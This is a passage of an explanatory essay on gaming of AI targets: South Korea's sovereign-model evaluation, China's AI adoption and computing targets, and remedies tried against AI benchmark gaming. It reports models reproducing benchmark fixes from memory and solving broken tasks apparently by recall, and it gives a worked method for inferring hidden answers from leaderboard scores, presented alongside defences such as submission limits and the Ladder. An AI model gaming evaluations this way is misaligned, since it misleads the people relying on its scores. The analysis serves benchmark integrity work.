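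Academics suggested making usability measurable instead. In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposes measures such as response time, running cost and results from industry trials. Lee would use a foreign index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 per cent of the total, because otherwise the state would spend its budget on climbing a foreign leaderboard. The second round's 25 points were already within that range, so this advice would have changed little.

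Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the ministry, announced a "moving target" for the third round. He said that agents, difficult reasoning and programming had become much more important worldwide during the second round, and that the ministry would set the new target with the companies. 서 (2026) reports this in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*.

Updating a target as the technology changes can keep developers from spending months on an outdated test. It also lets them influence the choice of test. If one team is strong in Korean and another in programming, each has a reason to persuade the ministry that its own strength is the new trend. The ministry can limit this by agreeing on the general areas with the teams and keeping the questions secret.

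At a parliamentary audit in October, critics said the state agency had prepared its secret mathematics questions in a hurry and with too few people to check them. The agency replied that outside experts had verified every question, as 이 (2026) reported in *독파모 수학 시험지 부실 지적…NIA "외부 검증 마쳐"*. Only 0.7 points separated first and last place on the state test, so a few faulty questions could have changed the order of the teams. Correcting them would not have saved Motif, however, because it needed 3.2 more points to catch LG and even full marks on the state test would have added only 2.3 to its total.

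### Is 95 per cent still the goal?

In August the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government needed to ask whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changed every three to six months. By September the government was reviewing the whole project, including whether to hold the third round. Bae later promised that it would go ahead.

*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry expected to choose two finalists in February 2027, though it had originally planned to choose them by the end of 2026. A separate programme to develop more advanced models is due to start in March with 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that companies would want the national models if the new programme produced better ones.

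Bae also described the project's aim differently in October, when he told parliament that the government wanted to bring the models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world. That aim sets no number, so the ministry could achieve it without coming near 95 per cent of the leading models' performance.

If the ministry eventually judges the project by the new aim, it will have changed the definition of success. It has been fairly open about why, acknowledging that foreign models had advanced faster than it expected when it set the original goal. A Soviet ministry could also report that it had fulfilled the plan after persuading planners to lower its target late in the year. In both cases, readers need to see the original target to interpret a later claim of success.

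### China's penetration targets

In August 2025, China's government set targets for how widely people use AI rather than how capable its models are. In its "AI Plus" guideline, the State Council (2025), the national cabinet, called for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030.

The guideline lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home devices and wearables as examples of smart terminals. It doesn't specify whether officials should count people, households, companies or devices, whether owning a device is enough, or how to combine devices and agents into one percentage.

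Whether China meets the target could easily depend on these choices. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 75 own a phone with some AI function, 40 used an AI assistant last month and 10 rely on an agent at work. The penetration rate is 75, 40 or 10 per cent, depending on the definition. If a phone maker adds an assistant to older phones through a software update, the first figure could rise to 90 per cent without any change in what people do.

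The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, reported that 515 million people, about 36.5 per cent of the population, were using generative AI in June 2025. By that definition, China had to nearly double its rate in two and a half years to reach the 70 per cent target. If owning an AI-capable device counts, the starting rate may have been much closer to the target.

### Eighty per cent of what?

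On 1 December 2026 the state news agency Xinhua published a much higher figure. Its article *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites data from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, that put the overall penetration rate of AI in "key industries" above 80 per cent. The article doesn't list these industries or explain what a company must do to count as using AI.

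The reported figure does not show that China met its 70 per cent target a year early. The target concerns smart devices and agents throughout the economy and society, while the figure concerns AI of any kind in selected industries, so it could be accurate and still be almost useless for measuring progress towards the target. For example, if 800 of 1,000 manufacturers use AI somewhere, their penetration rate is 80 per cent, even if most of them only use it to draft letters and none has an agent.

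A figure like this could go wrong in three ways. Suppose a city must get 70 per cent of its companies to use AI agents. If nobody has defined "use", officials can count every company with a chatbot on its website, and the problem is a vague measure. If the rules required weekly use and officials later accept a single trial, they have changed the definition. If they count companies that have never tried an agent, they have made a false report.

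The AI Plus target is a vague measure. Officials would be changing its definition if they presented the 80 per cent figure as proof that they had met it, but Xinhua doesn't report that anybody has done so. Neither the guideline nor the article is evidence of a false report.

Local officials have familiar reasons to inflate AI adoption figures. The State Council addressed its guideline to provincial governments as well as ministries, and local governments have since drawn up AI plans. Tests of China's statistics on output and air quality showed that some regional officials manipulated the figures in response to earlier targets. AI adoption figures would be easier to manipulate than air pollution figures because satellites don't measure adoption. The nearest substitute would be records that local officials don't control, such as how often companies in a city pay for or use AI services.

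Xinhua mentions more than 30 national bases for testing AI applications, including one in Jinan that is to produce 20 model applications for industrial software. Counting applications creates another temptation, because a base can reach 20 faster with simple applications than with difficult ones. Zhu Keli, an economist quoted in the article, says that many earlier applications never got beyond sample projects. He warns against putting concepts before practical results in areas such as education and health care.

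### Computing capacity and idle data centres

China's targets for computing power are much easier to measure. In October 2023 six government departments called for a national capacity of more than 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations per second) by 2025. Anyone with access to a data centre can count the processors and look up their speed. But capacity measures what the machines could do, so an idle data centre counts as much as a busy one.

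Reuters reported in July 2025 that a three-year building boom in China, much of it backed by local governments, had left a glut of computing capacity, with some data centres running at only 20 to 30 per cent. For example, a region that installs 1,000 units of computing and uses 25 per cent of them gets 250 units of useful work. A region that installs 400 units and uses 70 per cent gets 280, but scores less than half as well on installed capacity.

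This resembles the Soviet habit of producing whatever the plan counted. The buildings and processors existed, so it was not false reporting, and it may not have been deliberate gaming either. Investors had greatly overestimated demand for training AI models, and many of the new centres were in the west of the country, where electricity is cheap but customers are far away. We would expect low use from a capacity target, but also from an ordinary investment bubble.

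The central government responded. Reuters reported that the state planning agency was reviewing the sector and had tightened conditions for new projects, and that the industry ministry was working with state telecoms companies on a network to sell spare computing power. A month later, the AI Plus guideline also called for better connections between data centres and a closer match between supply and demand.

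One of the new conditions was a minimum rate of use. This is closer to what the government wants than capacity is, but an operator can still meet it by running calculations nobody needs. Counting only computing that customers pay for would make this gaming more expensive. The rule would still fail if the customer was a company owned by the same local government. Such a company could buy computing to help the data centre meet its target, as Soviet procurement offices paid for potatoes that did not exist.

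## Remedies tried on AI benchmarks

Benchmark operators choose the questions, decide who may enter and control what appears on the leaderboard, although they can't give developers orders as a ministry could.

### Hidden questions

The nonprofit ARC Prize designs its ARC-AGI benchmarks to test models on questions their developers haven't seen and so can't have memorized. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of tasks, which the models' developers agree not to retain, and saves a fully private set for its competition. Since November 2025, it has recognized only scores on hidden tasks as verified.

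Scores tend to be lower on hidden tasks. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found drops of 10 to 20 per cent, but only 13 of 66 papers reported both scores, and teams with a large drop had the least reason to report both. Security measures can also cause some of the drop. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that solved 76.1 per cent of the public tasks and 72.9 per cent of the semi-private ones. The agreement not to retain data meant that OpenAI's model had to run without tools, and connection failures caused further trouble.

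ARC Prize accepts outside entries on ARC-AGI-2 only if their public and semi-private scores differ by no more than three points. That is a strict limit for such small task sets. If each set had 120 tasks drawn at random and a system could solve 75 per cent of such tasks, its two scores would differ by more than three points nearly 60 per cent of the time. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty, which reduces the variation, but an honest entry could still fail.

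Developers can also prepare for hidden tasks by training on similar ones. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the benchmark's colours in its reasoning, although its prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. They concluded that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, and that the public and hidden tasks were similar enough for this to help. They couldn't tell how much this had raised scores or whether it was intentional.

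ARC Prize responded with a new kind of test, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), in which a model has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions and work out the goal. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, the test left little room for higher scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for that model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

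The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's earlier reasoning, and with it Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9 per cent score. Many reports then compared that score with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model had achieved with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8.

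OpenAI's features are available to any customer, so using them was legitimate. But hiding the questions did not stop a developer from choosing whichever of two test conditions made its results look better, and ARC Prize now publishes the results from both.

### Who owns the hidden test

When a test is kept secret, outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worry about companies such as Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. Such a company could choose questions that suit its customers. Even if it acted honestly, the people who wrote the training examples might prefer answers in their own style.

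Bansal and Maini simulated the second problem with AI models in place of human experts. They trained one copy of a small model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge both copies. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7 per cent of the time, and Claude preferred the copy trained on its own 60.9 per cent of the time. On a chess-style rating scale, the Claude-trained copy was 7 points behind the other when GPT-4o judged and 81 points ahead when Claude did.

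The simulation shows that the choice of judge can decide a close contest. But it can't show which judge was biased, because the result would be the same if Claude's student model were better and GPT-4o had failed to rate it higher. Bansal and Maini saw no sign of favouritism in Scale AI's actual rankings.

OpenAI had privileged access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch held out. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to disclose the partnership. OpenAI had made only a verbal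 promise not to train on the problems.

Later scores don't suggest that OpenAI's access to problems and solutions helped much. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that on Tier 4, the hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 per cent of those OpenAI could see and 50 per cent of those it couldn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 25 and 55 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had every problem, but Epoch held back some of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

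These comparisons are weak because the hidden Tier 4 problems may be easier. A better check would use models from OpenAI's rivals, which had no access to either group of problems. If those models also scored about 30 points higher on the hidden group, OpenAI's access gave it no visible advantage. If they scored 45 points higher, OpenAI may have gained about 15 points on the problems it could see.

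Keeping a benchmark's problems secret also makes mistakes in them harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch released a major update to FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only 12 of the 338 problems in the new version are public, so outsiders can check very few of them.

### Fresh questions

An operator can keep writing new questions instead of guarding old ones. LiveBench, which Truong and colleagues cite as an example, updates its tasks monthly from recent sources. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records each one's publication date, so users can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data end.

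Publication dates also make contamination visible. In 2024, LiveCodeBench reported that DeepSeek's programming models did much worse on LeetCode problems published since September 2023, while OpenAI's models stayed fairly steady. If the newer problems had only been harder, OpenAI's models should have done worse too. Similarly, GPT-4's performance fell sharply on Codeforces problems published after September 2021.

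An operator who regularly replaces a benchmark's questions has to trade freshness against precision. With 50 new questions a month, the score of a model that can solve half of them has a standard deviation of about seven points, which is too large to distinguish models of similar ability. Pooling six months of questions reduces this to about three points, but a model released at the end of that period may have trained on the early ones. To compare several models fairly, an operator can use only questions newer than the latest training data of any of them.

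Fresh questions also don't stop developers from practising on years of old contest problems. An agent with web access may find a solution within hours of a contest, unless the operator restricts the test run as Cursor did.

### Retiring a worn-out test

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as an improved set of 500 real programming problems, and developers widely reported their scores on it. OpenAI stopped using the test in February 2026. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some automatic tests, for instance, required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

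About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, are faulty in this way. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could not score much above 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the test. Each could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

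OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A day later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported that 15 to 24 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were unsolvable. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and notes that the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

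Some broken tasks don't lower scores because their tests let incomplete work pass. Excluding those, AI-assisted reviewers judged about 23 per cent of the tasks to be broken, which should have kept honest scores below about 77 per cent. The best score was higher, so models probably solved some broken tasks by remembering or looking up the original fix, though they may have guessed a few correctly.

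OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the faults in a test it had helped create and then in the replacement it had recommended. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also calls the older test "flawed". But OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and a developer equally free to drop tests could abandon a sound one because its own models had fallen behind. The replacement also failed quickly, much like the reforms in the Soviet "treadmill of reforms".

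### Limits on submissions

A developer can learn about hidden answers from the scores alone. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports exact scores. A cheat submits 200 sets of random answers and reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half. For each question, the cheat then picks the answer that most of the 200 sets now give. This final entry will score about 64 per cent, although the cheat has never looked at a question and would still get only 50 per cent on a new test.

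The simplest defence is to limit submissions. The ImageNet competition allowed two a week in 2015, when its organizers found that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions in under six months. The rules would have allowed about 48 in that time, and 200 would have taken nearly two years. Baidu had announced an error rate of 4.58 per cent, just ahead of Google's 4.82. The organizers barred the team for a year, and Baidu apologized.

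Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a subtler defence in *The Ladder* (2015). The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 80, the leaderboard still shows 80 for an entry that scores 80.6, but shows 81.3 rounded to 81. With a margin of five points, the cheat in the example of random answers would see the same score almost every time and learn almost nothing.

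Blum and Hardt proved that with this method the leaderboard's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, and they tested it on entries from a past Kaggle competition. But the method also hides real progress smaller than the margin, and leading models are often less than a point apart. As Truong and colleagues explain, such methods stop developers from fitting a fixed set of questions, but not from learning what kinds of tasks the evaluator uses and specializing in those.

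### What Arena changed

Selective disclosure needs a different remedy, because the published scores are real. Singh and colleagues found that large companies had privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, and asked for five changes. The right-hand column shows Arena's rules as of October 2026, as stated in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Requested change | Arena's rule |
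|---|---|
| Publish every private variant's score permanently | Not adopted; only the developer sees it |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted; no stated limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Not adopted; public models usually have equal chances of appearing |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

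The list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer tested it anonymously before release, until "enough" new votes come in. LMArena had promised to do this only for developers that tested more than ten models at once, and only until 2,000 new votes came in. The final rule covers more developers but doesn't specify a number of votes. Arena added a filter against suspicious voting patterns in the same week as the rule, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

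Arena's clearest improvement addresses the Llama 4 problem. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customized model. Developers who want a score at launch must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. If it isn't, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Arena now promises to share less data than it once did. It promised in its 2025 policy to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the April version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promised only "a fraction" of its data, and the October rules say the same. The original audit would therefore be harder to repeat. The October rules also guarantee only that a fifth of battles will be between public models, so up to four-fifths could include a private variant.

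Arena may have a financial reason to keep private testing. *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, by the commercial research firm Sacra, reports that developers pay Arena for private evaluations. This doesn't show that anyone can buy a better rank, but a strict limit on variants could reduce Arena's revenue, much as stricter inspection would have reduced a Soviet ministry's output.

Developers can also revise scores they have already announced. The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found five changed figures. The model's hallucination rate went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, and some of the changes favoured its rivals. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI proposed that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published score. This would take little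 effort and make it easier to tell a correction from a search for the best number.

### Submissions that rivals can inspect

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, has a stricter system. Companies submit their code and settings with their results, and competitors review one another's entries before publication. Auditors also examine selected entries. Competitors have the expertise to spot tricks and a reason to report them, whereas a Soviet factory's control department had strong reasons to keep quiet.

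Review can miss gaming, but a benchmark's organizers can still act after results are published. In 2024 SPEC, an industry group that runs tests of computer processors, withdrew its approval from more than 2,600 published results for Intel processors. Some of these results had stood for more than a year. Intel's compiler, which translates programs into processor instructions, contained an optimization that relied on advance knowledge of one program in the test. The optimization did make that program faster, but it would have helped few others.

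Neither organization tests how capable a language model is, and their methods are hard to apply to such tests. Reviewers can check code that a company has to submit, but a language model's score also depends on training data that developers keep secret. ARC Prize inspects the code of outside entries, which must be open source. For commercial models, it requires the developer to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers discourage overfitting. That theory fails if customers choose models by the same scores.

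ARC Prize can remove results and ban developers, permanently if necessary. It must also publish its results within 30 days of a model's release, whatever sponsors want, so a developer can't bury a released model's bad score. But the deadline doesn't cover variants that the developer never releases. ARC Prize has some discretion over its own rules. Its policy limits each run to $10,000, yet every Astra run it published cost more than $17,000.

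### Indices with changing parts

Success on a single test has less effect on an index that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra set records on ARC-AGI-3, but The Next Web reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor. Artificial Analysis soon replaced that version of the index with one that had harder tasks and more private tests, which it said would prevent gaming. Changing the tests in an index also makes it riskier to prepare narrowly for one of them, since a developer may pay for practice data for a test that is then removed.

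An operator can also fix a part of the scoring that rewards the wrong thing. Arena's ranking of AI agents used to score models on how often they fixed a mistake after a user corrected them. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90 per cent, while one that made a single mistake and didn't fix it would score zero. In September 2026 Arena began giving credit for getting things right the first time. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* lists further changes in November, when Arena retired one measure and renamed another.

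Each revision makes old and new scores harder to compare, unless the operator reruns the old models. Revisions also give the operator influence over the ranking, as the dispute over South Korea's scoring formula showed. Developers can still train for the parts that are public.

### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence shows that they detect or reduce gaming, starting with the strongest.

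| Remedy | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Some models' scores drop where their training data end | Practice on similar questions |
| Hidden questions | Lower scores than on public tasks | Similar practice, choice of harness |
| Audited submissions | SPEC's withdrawal of Intel's results | Secret training data |
| Submission limits | Baidu's ban; a mathematical proof for the Ladder | Extra accounts |
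| Retirement | Documented faults in the old test | Faults in its replacement |
| Disclosure rules | Changed rules, but no measured effect on scores | Unreleased variants |
| Changing indices | Operators' own reasons for the changes | Training for the public parts |

Restricted test runs would also rank near the top, because Cursor measured how far the same models' scores fell on the same tasks. Disclosure ranks low mainly because Arena never tried the strongest version, which is to publish every variant's score. That would expose selective disclosure directly, which fresh or hidden questions cannot do.

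That remedy is still a proposal, as are a public limit on private variants, Truong and colleagues' randomly drawn tests, and the statements of financial interests that Bansal and Maini want from private evaluators. The Ladder is supported by a proof and a trial on old competition data, but it too remains a proposal for language model leaderboards.
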